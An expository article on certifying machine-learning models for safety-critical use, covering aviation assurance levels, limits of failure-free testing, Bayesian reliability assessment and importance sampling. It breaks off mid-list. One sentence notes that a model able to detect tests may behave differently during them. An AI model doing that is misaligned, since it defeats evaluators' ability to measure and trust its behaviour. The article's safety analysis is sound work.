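# Certifying machine-learning models for safety-critical use: testing, verification and the information gap between developers and buyers

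## What certification has to show, and why learned models make it hard

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage. Examples include flight controls, car brakes, ventilators, railway signals and reactor shutdown systems, and most are subject to some government oversight. Since the early 2010s engineers have been adding machine learning to such systems, often to interpret camera images that nobody knows how to handle with hand-written rules. This produces a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from parameters that a training procedure fits to data rather than from instructions that engineers write. Approving a learned model for safety-critical use is hard because the established approval methods were developed for programs that people write and other people can read.

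Certification is a formal statement by an authority or independent body that a product, process or organisation meets set requirements. It is based on a conformity assessment, in which the maker or a third party checks whether the product meets those requirements. Much of the work is verification, showing that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation, showing that it does what its users need in its real setting. A system can pass verification and still fail validation if its stated requirements are wrong.

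*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives the example of a camera model that the company Xwing built to find runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The model takes an image and outputs the positions of the runway's four corners, which ordinary software uses to calculate the aircraft's position. Detecting a pedestrian with a car's camera is much the same problem.

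Several parties have a stake in whether the detector works. The developer trains it, and the integrator fits it into an aircraft along with the navigation and flight controls. The buyer, perhaps an airline, operates the aircraft. A regulator sets the rules and in aviation also grants the certificate, but in other fields a separate certifier may do the assessment. Passengers and people who live under the approach path bear the physical risk but have no part in these deals. One firm can hold several roles. Xwing, for example, developed the detector, designed the flight system around it and ran its own cargo airline. Regulators also get involved at different stages. According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, aircraft makers generally involve their regulator early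 in development, whereas carmakers more often meet theirs near the end.

### How severity sets the target

No system is free of risk, so whoever signs a certificate has to decide whether the system is safe enough, for what use, and on what evidence. The National Academies treat risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how bad it is, and call a system safe when its risk falls below the level that society tolerates in that context. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft can differ between commercial and military service. A certificate therefore needs to state the conditions in which the makers intend the system to work, such as weather, roads or patients. These conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). For the runway detector, they would include the airports, the time of day, the angle of descent and the distance from the runway.

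Aviation uses numbers to define what is safe enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets them out for large transport aircraft. Engineers list the ways each function can fail and judge the worst effect of each failure. The severity of that effect determines how rare the failure must be and the assurance level, a grade of required rigour that runs from A down to E.

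| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ | D |
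| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none set | E |

Other industries use safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, where 4 is the strictest. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example for SIL 1 and electronic flight controls for SIL 4.

The FAA traces the figure of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours to a rough calculation by the British officials who certified Concorde. In the 1960s, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these. That set a limit of one per ten million hours for all catastrophic system failures combined. Adding up every hazard against this limit proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred such failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them: 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The target thus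 applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft, and the FAA does not treat it as an accident-rate goal. Testers cannot simply observe such a rate, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

The FAA's rules also forbid any single failure from leading to catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. An integrator therefore cannot rely on a runway detector alone to guide a landing. Xwing's design compares the detector's output with satellite and radio guidance. It also includes a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks a model during operation and can override it or trigger a fallback. Xwing's monitor checks for problems such as a sudden jump in the estimated position.

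With those safeguards in place, Durand and colleagues class a missed runway as a major failure, at level C, and set an illustrative target of one miss in 10,000 approaches. This is somewhat lenient, since at one approach per flight hour it would allow ten times the FAA's maximum rate of major failures on large aircraft. A missed runway is a loss of function, but *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* also counts malfunction and unintended function as failures. A detector that places the runway corners fifty metres to the left may well be more dangerous than one that reports nothing.

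### How engineers approve ordinary software

Engineers know roughly how often parts such as pumps and relays break, and they can combine those rates into a probability that the whole system will fail. Programming mistakes, by contrast, are in the software from the first day and cause a failure whenever the right inputs arrive. As Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* points out, there is no agreed way to calculate how often that will be. A simple device can be tested exhaustively, but the FAA accepts that this can be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can determine all the states they might enter. It allows developers to rely instead on development assurance, which means planned, systematic work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

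The usual guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew when it descends below a certain height with the landing gear up. Engineers break that requirement into high-level software requirements, break those into more detailed ones, and write code for each. They must also be able to trace the code back to the requirements. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for this work, describes doing this for every line of source code, so that the program contains no code without a purpose. Reviewers read the requirements and the code, and testers derive their tests from the requirements.

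Testers then check which parts of the code their tests have exercised, a measure called structural coverage. The strictest version, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the gear warning sounds only when the aircraft is low, descending and has its gear up, four tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false. Any code the tests never reach has to be explained or removed, which is how stray functions are found.

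All this gives good grounds for thinking that the program does what its requirements call for and little else. Concluding that it is also safe enough to fly takes a further inference, and DO-178C leaves the argument for that inference largely implicit. Many industries set out such an argument in a safety case, a structured document that argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. NASA researchers had to reconstruct one for DO-178C, first in Holloway's exploratory paper, *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, and then in a 2018 report for the FAA. Holloway notes that the previous edition of the standard had been the main route to approval for about two decades. That long record supports the inference, but it comes from programs written by people.

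### What changes with a learned model

The same procedure is hard to apply to the runway detector. The code is easy to review, since most of it multiplies large arrays of numbers, but the ability to recognise a runway lies in the numbers, called parameters. Durand and colleagues explain that engineers cannot trace these parameters to requirements because there are millions of them, different subsets matter for different images, and training sets their values without reference to physics or to any written requirement. Xwing also began with a network that others had already trained on general collections of photographs, so some of the values come from pictures unrelated to aviation. Structural coverage also loses most of its meaning, because a single photograph makes the computer run nearly every line of the network's code, whether the answer is right or wrong.

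Data largely replaces the written specification. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, describe this as a shift from deduction to induction, in which a procedure infers rules from examples instead of programmers writing them down. Outside contractors labelled the runway edges in Xwing's images, in effect writing part of the specification, and staff checked a random sample of each batch. The specification can never be complete, because nobody can photograph every runway in every light, so safety depends on the model behaving sensibly in cases its examples don't cover.

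A model can also learn the wrong feature from its training examples. The National Academies mention a model for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A runway detector could similarly learn to rely on the grass beside the tarmac. If the test images contain the same correlation, the model passes verification with high scores, and the fault appears only when someone checks whether it works in the real setting.

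Small changes to the input can also make a learned model fail. In a well-known case, researchers added a pattern invisible to the human eye to a photograph of a school bus, and an image classifier labelled the result an ostrich. Others have fooled vision systems with stickers on physical objects. The National Academies report that models had not got much beyond 70 percent accuracy on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to such manipulation. Durand and colleagues think a deliberate attack is unlikely at the scale of an airport, which seems fair, but they add that small variations also arise in normal operation. Ordinary software can change its output abruptly too, but the threshold is visible in the code, so a tester can test either side of it. Nobody knows where all the thresholds are in a network with millions of parameters.

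Certification is also hard because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it encounters in use. This can happen when the training images leave out part of the ODD, when some of them come from a simulator, or when cases that were rare in training become common. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging model that is trained on a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients. The usual check is external validation, which means testing a model on data from places or times that played no part in its development. Xwing instead deliberately trained its detector on the 65 airports where its aircraft flew, plus alternates, so that the training data would cover every runway the model was likely to encounter. The company kept whole landings out of training for the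 final test, which guards against some ways of overestimating the model's performance. But the result is evidence about known runways, and has little bearing on a new airport or on a familiar one after the runway has been repainted.

An alarm meant to flag unfamiliar inputs can also miss some of them, because a network learns only the features that help with its training task, and a new kind of object may differ in a feature the network never learned to represent. Engineers can test the alarm on novelties they have thought of, but they have to assume that these resemble the ones the model will meet later. In the National Academies' view, nobody can check that assumption before deployment.

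Durand and colleagues propose treating the model as a black box and estimating its failure rate across the ODD. Certifiers approve ordinary software based on how it was developed, because nobody can calculate its failure rate. Under this proposal, they would approve a learned model largely on its estimated failure rate, because nobody can trace how the model works. Durand and colleagues cut their demonstration short after 33 rounds of simulation to show a shortfall. The estimated failure rate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or about one failure in 170, against a target of one in 10,000. One remedy they suggest is to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performs better. Narrowing the claim this way makes it stronger, but the operator gets a system that does less.

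### Two engineering communities

The National Academies illustrate the overall gap by comparing the 97.0 percent accuracy of the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the 99.9999999 percent that safety engineers commonly expect of a critical system. The comparison is loose. The accuracy figure comes from a network published in 2019 and counts mistakes per photograph, most of them harmless, while aviation's 10⁻⁹ counts catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Still, the difference of seven orders of magnitude is too large for a change of units or a newer model to eliminate, and the committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone. The surrounding system has to tolerate a component that will sometimes be wrong, for instance by adding radar to a camera or by slowing a car when the model is unsure what lies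 ahead.

The National Academies committee's main finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and very little contact with each other. Researchers usually try to reduce the average error over a whole data set, which training can achieve by doing slightly better on common cases and worse on the rare ones that safety engineers worry about most. The committee criticises researchers who seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks. It also reports scepticism in safety engineering, where some standards forbid certain uses of machine learning outright.

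Their proposed process borrows from both. Engineers would divide the ODD into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and set an error target and a data requirement for each, so that good results on empty motorways could not hide bad ones at crossings. A separate team would collect the test data. Each model would also have to estimate its own uncertainty accurately. If it gives a 99 percent probability that a pedestrian is heading for one of a set of places, that should prove true 99 times in 100.

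Durand and colleagues consider an understanding of the model's inner layers useful for debugging but unnecessary for certification, which they think should depend on the performance of the whole. The National Academies committee disagrees. It wants engineers to be able to see which parts of an image drive an answer, so that they can catch a model that relies on an irrelevant feature such as snow. Durand and colleagues' position holds if the test data truly represent the conditions of use. Because that is the hardest thing to establish, the committee's position seems stronger, although the committee also lists reliable explanation methods among the unsolved research problems.

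The study reports expert judgment of the field as of the end of 2024, not experimental results. The New Lines Institute (2026), a policy research group, similarly argues that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical work will continue to limit its economic benefits. Aviation authorities have begun to write guidance specific to learned components.

The developer holds most of this evidence. Xwing's engineers know which images they trained on, where the labels were poor, how many versions they tried and what the failures looked like. An airline that bought the detector would see a certificate, a manual and perhaps an accuracy figure. Economists call this gap between what sellers and buyers know about quality information asymmetry, and it can make it hard for good products to sell for more than bad ones. Aviation already has a mild form of the problem. The FAA notes that the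 holder of an aircraft's original certificate may refuse to give proprietary data to another company that wants to modify the aircraft. The second company might then have to produce the safety assessment for the affected parts itself. The buyer of a learned model is in a weaker position, because even full access to the code would reveal little about how the model behaves. The National Academies recommend steps towards disclosing the models, the training and test data, the test methods and the results of monitoring in service, so that testing laboratories and consumer groups can tell users what the risks are.

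## What failure-free testing can prove about rare failures

Durand and colleagues propose that certifiers approve a learned model based on its failure rate, which requires someone to measure that rate. The obvious way is to run the model for a long time and count the failures. For the worst failures the count will usually be zero, so certifiers need to know what they can conclude about the rate from a run without failures.

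### The basic bound

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of r failures per hour, and each hour's result is independent of the others. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then exp(−rT). Testers usually choose T so that a system with failure rate r would have only a 5 percent chance of running that long without failing. Setting exp(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT = ln 20, or about 3, so the test has to last about 3/r hours. If the system doesn't fail in that time, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below r. The test has to last about 4.6/r hours for 99 percent confidence and about 0.7/r hours for 50 percent.

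The 95 percent confidence level means that a system with failure rate r or worse passes the test at most one time in twenty, not that a system that passes has a 95 percent probability of having a failure rate below r. If a hundred developers each submit a system that fails at rate r, about five will pass, all of them by mistake.

Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would still need 34 years, and nobody could change the software during that time. Testing can feasibly support weaker claims, including the illustrative target that Durand and colleagues set for their runway detector.

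| Failure rate to rule out | Test with no failures | Test with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| One missed runway in 10,000 approaches | 30,000 approaches | 47,000 approaches |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour (major failures) | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 474,000 hours (54 years) |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (hazardous) | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 47 million hours (5,400 years) |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (catastrophic) | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.7 billion hours (541,000 years) |

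The tests in the last column are longer because a bad system can pass in two ways, with no failures or with exactly one. The tester has to solve exp(−rT) × (1 + rT) = 0.05, which gives rT = 4.74. Allowing two failures raises rT to 6.3. Testers should decide how many failures to allow before they start. Suppose a developer plans for no failures, sees one, and extends the test to 4.74/r. A system with a failure rate of exactly r then passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, because it can pass with no failures in the original test or with one failure in the extended test.

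### Deaths per mile

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation. It calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in the six years to 2015.

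The blog Driverless Future argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, which gives 291 million miles. That seems right, since deaths in the same crash are not independent events, but it changes the result little.

A failure-free test of 275 million miles is likely to show that a car is as good as a human driver only if the car is in fact much better. A car that was exactly as good would cause about three deaths over that distance on average, and would pass the test, which allows none, only one time in twenty. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, a car would have to be about 13 times safer than the average driver.

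Showing that a car is only somewhat safer than human drivers takes billions of miles. Suppose the fleet's true death rate is 20 percent below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. Chance alone commonly moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is only just wide enough to count as evidence at the 95 percent level. Kalra and Paddock calculate that, even over this distance, a fleet that really is 20 percent safer would fail to show it half the time. Raising its chance of success to 80 percent takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the hundred cars. The distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the improvement, so showing a 5 percent improvement takes 215 billion miles. These calculations treat the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, but it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million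 miles between 1994 and 2013.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all arrived at billions of miles by using the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Working from crash data, Young concludes that a few million miles or some multiple of that will usually be enough to validate a "Vision Zero" criterion for fatal crashes, although Sweden, where human drivers already cause so few, would need 1.9 billion. The objection has limited force against Kalra and Paddock. Their worked examples expect more than 40 deaths, enough for the bell curve to fit well, and they don't use it for the 275 million miles, which is well short of billions anyway. The objection is stronger against their charts, which also apply the bell curve to much larger improvements, where they would expect far fewer deaths. Much of the disagreement seems to be about which claim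 a fleet should have to prove.

Waymo's study of its driverless cars' crashes covers roughly 270 million miles. Assuming, purely for the calculation, that nobody died over that distance, we could be 95 percent confident that the cars' death rate was below 1.11 per 100 million miles, a limit slightly above the human rate of 1.09. We could be 77 percent confident that the cars were at least twice as safe as human drivers, but only 25 percent confident that they were at least ten times as safe. A single death would raise the 95 percent limit to 1.76. The human rate is also a doubtful benchmark for a taxi fleet, because it covers every kind of road and includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate.

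The same distance provides much stronger evidence about less severe harm. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 20 percent improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. A fleet can therefore have solid evidence that it injures fewer people while the evidence on deaths remains weak. Whether fewer injuries suggest fewer deaths depends on whether injury crashes and fatal crashes have the same causes, which mileage alone can't show.

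### Why debugging does not shorten the test

Software engineers ran into this problem long before driverless cars. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Waiting for the first failure would take 1.1 million years on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure would be too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

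Butler and Finelli also examined a popular way around the problem, the reliability growth model. Engineers test a program until it fails, repair the fault and resume testing. They fit a curve to the improving results and extrapolate to the latest version, which they have hardly tested. Butler and Finelli applied the method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but at ten inputs per second, testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd fault to appear.

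*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes a law of diminishing returns in finding and repairing faults. Common faults show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and repairing each one improves the program less. In large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation.

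Failure-free testing can be practical for some systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting Butler and Finelli's requirement takes only 1.3 years of testing. This doesn't help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs per second, but it helps with equipment that has to respond only when something else has gone wrong. Engineers measure the reliability of such equipment per demand instead of per hour. By Littlewood's figures, about 4,600 demands without a failure give 99 percent confidence that the equipment fails no more than once per 1,000 demands. The same confidence in no more than one failure per 10,000 takes about 46,000. After Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was licensed, engineers ran a test of about 46,000 demands on its reactor protection software. Before licensing,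 the experts had agreed that their evidence supported one failure in 1,000 demands but not the one in 10,000 originally required. After engineers re-examined the safety case for the whole plant, the weaker figure proved to be enough.

In 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded that a system that has run for T hours without failure has a 50:50 chance of surviving another T hours. One way to derive this is to start by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After T hours without failure, the plausibility of each rate r is proportional to exp(−rT), so low rates dominate. Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over all the rates, weighted by their plausibility, gives T/(T + t), which is one half when t equals T. By this rule, a system that has run for a year without failing has a 99 percent chance of getting through the next three and a half days. The rule also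 implies that it takes a billion failure-free hours to bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion.

These limits apply to what anyone can demonstrate before a system enters service, and engineers may well achieve more than that. Littlewood notes that civil aircraft have since met the claims their makers made in advance, but also that engineers who were no less competent were responsible for the Ariane 5 rocket disaster.

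### Counting what engineers already know

The 50:50 rule assumes that the assessor knows nothing before the test, which is rarely true. Engineers will have reviewed the design, run simulations and perhaps verified parts of the system before it goes on the road. Bayesian inference can take this evidence into account. The assessor states how plausible each failure rate was before the test, as a probability distribution called the prior, and uses the test results to update it. But nobody can justify a complete distribution over failure rates this small. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience may introduce optimism that no evidence supports.

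Conservative Bayesian inference does not require the assessor to specify a complete prior, only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. Mathematicians find the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the test results are taken into account, and the assessor uses it. Anyone who accepts the stated beliefs and the model of how failures occur must be at least this confident.

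Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to RAND's problem, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended it. In their main example, a company aims to build a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with a death rate of ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, and an assessor is 90 percent confident before road testing that the company has succeeded. The assessor has to prove only that the car is as safe as human drivers, with a death rate of p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

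If nobody dies in the test, the worst prior puts 90 percent of the probability exactly at ε and 10 percent just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to detect. The odds that the car is acceptable then start at 9 to 1. Reaching 95 percent confidence means raising them to 19 to 1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by exp((p − ε)n), so the fleet needs ln(19/9) ÷ (p − ε) miles, or about 69 million, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence needs 476 million.

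The same formula requires 273 million miles for a starting confidence of 50 percent, almost the same as RAND's result, and no miles for 95 percent. The reduction in miles therefore comes from the starting confidence, which the assessor has to justify with other evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple backup that contains no machine learning, such as one that brings the car safely to a stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. In the 2019 paper, they describe supporting beliefs strong enough for the safety levels that people now want from these cars as an unsolved problem. Given only these starting beliefs, no number of failure-free miles supports a claim stricter than ε.

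The method requires far more testing once a death occurs. The assessor's belief that the car is probably at least as good as the target is compatible with a car so good that a death is almost impossible. Zhao and colleagues set the floor at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, to allow for events such as a tyre failing on a motorway. After one death, the worst prior places the assessor's 90 percent confidence at that floor, where a death would be so unlikely that most of the confidence shifts to the car being worse than the target. Their formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles for the parity claim, up from 69 million with no deaths, whereas the basic bound rises only from 275 to 435 million. Much of the increase depends on the floor. With a floor of one death in 10¹² miles, the total would be about 920 million.

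Assessors can also go wrong by reusing a cautious prior from a different calculation. The worst-case prior for the probability that the failure rate is below p differs from the one for the average failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that swapping them gives answers that are too optimistic.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a runtime monitor that either lets a car's planned manoeuvre go ahead or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but operating records often count failures without giving their type. A cautious assessor loses little by using the bare count until a failure occurs, because until then the required test is the same with or without the types.

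After one failure, the amount of further testing needed can depend heavily on whether the assessor knows the type of failure or only the count. If the assessor's evidence sets a minimum for the overall failure rate but not for the rate of each type, a sceptic can say that a good monitor would never make this particular kind of mistake, so this monitor is not a good one. No amount of further testing then restores the lost confidence, yet an assessor who had only the count would have calculated a finite test and thought it conservative. If the evidence does set a minimum for each type, further testing can restore confidence, but it can take around 1,000 times as much as the count alone suggests. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures between the two types and using the lowest. Their failure targets are illustrative and don't translate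 into crashes per mile, so the result is best read as a warning that a total number of failures gives a buyer less information than it appears to.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All of these results assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Littlewood points out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that its reliability in one environment can't be calculated from tests in another. Suppose a car causes 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles on dry roads and 50 on snow. It has a 76 percent chance of completing 275 million dry miles without a death. But if 5 percent of its miles in service are on snow, its overall rate will be 2.6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human figure. Learned models are especially vulnerable to such distribution shift, because conditions that are rare in the training data are often rare in testing too. Engineers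 can deliberately test more in dangerous conditions, often in simulation, but they then have to correct for the oversampling before they can state a failure rate. A general-purpose model that can detect tests may behave differently during them, so even realistic test cases may not give a fair sample.

Failure-free testing also assumes that trials are independent, which is doubtful for any system that works from video. A camera may capture hundreds of nearly identical images during one landing, and a detector that reads the first correctly will probably read the rest correctly too. Counting each image as a trial would greatly overstate the evidence, which is a good reason to count whole approaches, as Durand and colleagues do. Tests of a hundred cars in one city aren't fully independent either, because the cars share the same weather and roadworks.

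Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, built doubts about independence into the conservative method and found that failure-free tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. A very long run without failure may mean that the system is reliable, or that it is stuck in easy conditions where even a poor system would do well. The longer the run, the more weight a sceptic can give to the second explanation. In some of their scenarios, an assessor ends up less confident in a system that never fails than in one that fails a few times. In other cases, assuming independence does no harm. An assessor should therefore check how sensitive the result is to that assumption before testing begins, because with too little initial confidence the testing is futile.

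Testers also have to notice every failure. Deaths are obvious, but a runway detector that is wrong by a few metres on a clear day may cause no visible trouble, and testers will record a success unless they have an independent measurement of the aircraft's position. If they catch only half the failures, a clean test of length 3/r supports a claim of 2r instead of r. A monitor that intervenes is even harder to judge. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on their model of the other road users. The human benchmark is also incomplete, because some crashes go unreported. Including them roughly doubles the human crash rate in Kalra and Paddock's figures, from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles.

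Serious crashes are rare, but human safety drivers take over from the car more often, and California makes companies report these take-overs. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 528 take-overs from 51 months of Waymo's tests, and estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next one. They consider this estimate useful for planning tests but unsuitable for judging safety. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly, and sometimes neither driver nor car detects a danger and they avoid a crash by luck. As the car improves, the driver may also trust it more and watch it less. A regulator that used the figure would give companies a reason to reduce take-overs even where this did not reduce danger.

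### After a software update

The last big assumption is that the system stays the same during and after the test. Driverless cars get regular updates, and a fatal crash would almost certainly lead to another update. Littlewood's conservative advice is to treat a program as new after any repair and count only its failure-free operation since then. A repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and past improvement gives no assurance about the latest change. Under Littlewood's rule, RAND's hundred cars would need another 12.5 years of failure-free driving for every new version.

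The rule seems too harsh for a small correction that reviewers can read line by line. It seems more reasonable for retraining a learned model, because retraining can change millions of parameters at once, and nobody can identify which behaviour stayed the same.

Zhao and colleagues worked out a middle course. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again takes the worst prior that fits. Return to the example in which the old version drove 69 million miles without a death and just reached 95 percent confidence in parity with human drivers. The new version's requirement for the same claim depends steeply on the stated confidence:

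| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | none |
| 99 percent | about 19 million |
| 80 percent | about 170 million |

The new version in the bottom row needs more miles than the 69 million the old version needed starting from nothing. This is because the assessor began with a 90 percent belief that the old version met the design target. That belief applies to the new version only through its resemblance to the old one, and a 20 percent doubt about the resemblance outweighs the benefit of the old miles. In the worst case, the old car was nearly perfect and the update made it worse, and no mileage on the old car is evidence against that possibility. Adding more failure-free miles on the old version eventually makes matters worse, because the record then fits this worst case better than any other explanation. An assessor who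 can justify the 90 percent belief for the new version directly would do better to start again with that.

The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city. It also quantifies a kind of argument that regulators already accept without numbers, such as a medical device's "substantial equivalence" to an earlier one. The hard part is justifying the 99 percent figure. Zhao and colleagues mention regression tests, which rerun old cases to check that nothing has got worse, along with simulation before release and safety constraints on training. But regression tests cover only saved cases, and the concern with a learned model is mostly about how it handles other cases.

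## Searching for rare failures in simulation

Simulators let developers run far more tests than they could on real roads or runways, without endangering anyone. The simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws random scenarios in the proportions expected in service, runs the system in each one and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is r and there are N runs, the estimate is typically off by a fraction of about 1/√(rN). Estimating a rate of one in a million to within 10 percent takes 100/r runs, or 100 million. At one second per run, this takes about three years on one computer, or just over a day on a thousand. For a rate of one in a billion, the thousand computers need about three years. The 3/r rule requires only 3 million failure-free runs for a one-in-a-million claim, but it gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate.

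Testers use simulation both to find failures, so that engineers can fix them, and to estimate how often failures will occur, which a certifier with a numerical target needs to know. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats these as separate tasks that call for different algorithms. A search for failures concentrates on dangerous scenarios, so the share of its runs that fail doesn't show how often the system would fail in use. Finding a failure also proves little by itself, because almost any car will crash if another driver swerves into it at the last moment.

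### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a failure rate from scenarios that are riskier than real ones. The tester draws each scenario x from a distribution q that contains more dangerous cases than the real distribution p. To correct for this, the tester gives each failure a weight of p(x)/q(x), its probability in service divided by its probability in the test. The estimate is

r ≈ (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

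where f is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. This is correct on average as long as q can produce every failure that can happen under p.

Suppose one approach in 10,000 has low sun glaring off a wet runway. A runway detector misses the runway on 1 percent of these approaches and on no others, so its failure rate is one in a million. The tester puts glare in half of the simulated approaches and corrects for this by giving each miss a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 have glare and about 100 of those end in a miss. The estimated failure rate is then 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000, or one in a million. Chance moves a count of 100 by about 10, so the error is around 10 percent. Plain simulation would need about 100 million runs to get the same error.

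The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the tester has overlooked one of the ways the detector fails. Suppose the detector also misses one runway in 200,000 in ordinary light, which raises its true failure rate to six in a million. Approaches in ordinary light have a weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of those with glare. About 95 percent of the time, a test of 20,000 runs will include no misses in ordinary light. The tester will then report a failure rate of one in a million, a sixth of the true rate, with an error bar of 10 percent. In most of the other cases, a single miss in ordinary light will raise the estimate to about one in 10,000, which is 17 times the true rate.

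According to Corso and colleagues' survey, very large weights are a warning sign of a badly chosen q. Equivalently, the warning sign is a small effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. That check would not help here, because the effective sample size over all the runs is 10,000, which looks adequate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees that hold for a finite number of runs. Guarantees of this kind usually depend on the largest possible weight, so a valid error bar in this example would be very wide.

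Weights are especially hard to control when a scenario unfolds over time, because its total weight is the product of the ratios at every step. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 400 steps gives a total weight of about 300 million. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) finds that earlier methods don't scale to such long sequences. Its algorithm chooses each disturbance according to the current state of the simulation.

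The ideal q would produce only failures, in their real proportions, and would give an exact answer. But nobody can construct it without already knowing the failure rate, so practical methods approximate it:

- The cross-entropy method starts with near misses and gradually tightens the definition of failure, refitting q each time. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the estimates become less stable when failures fall into several separate regions.
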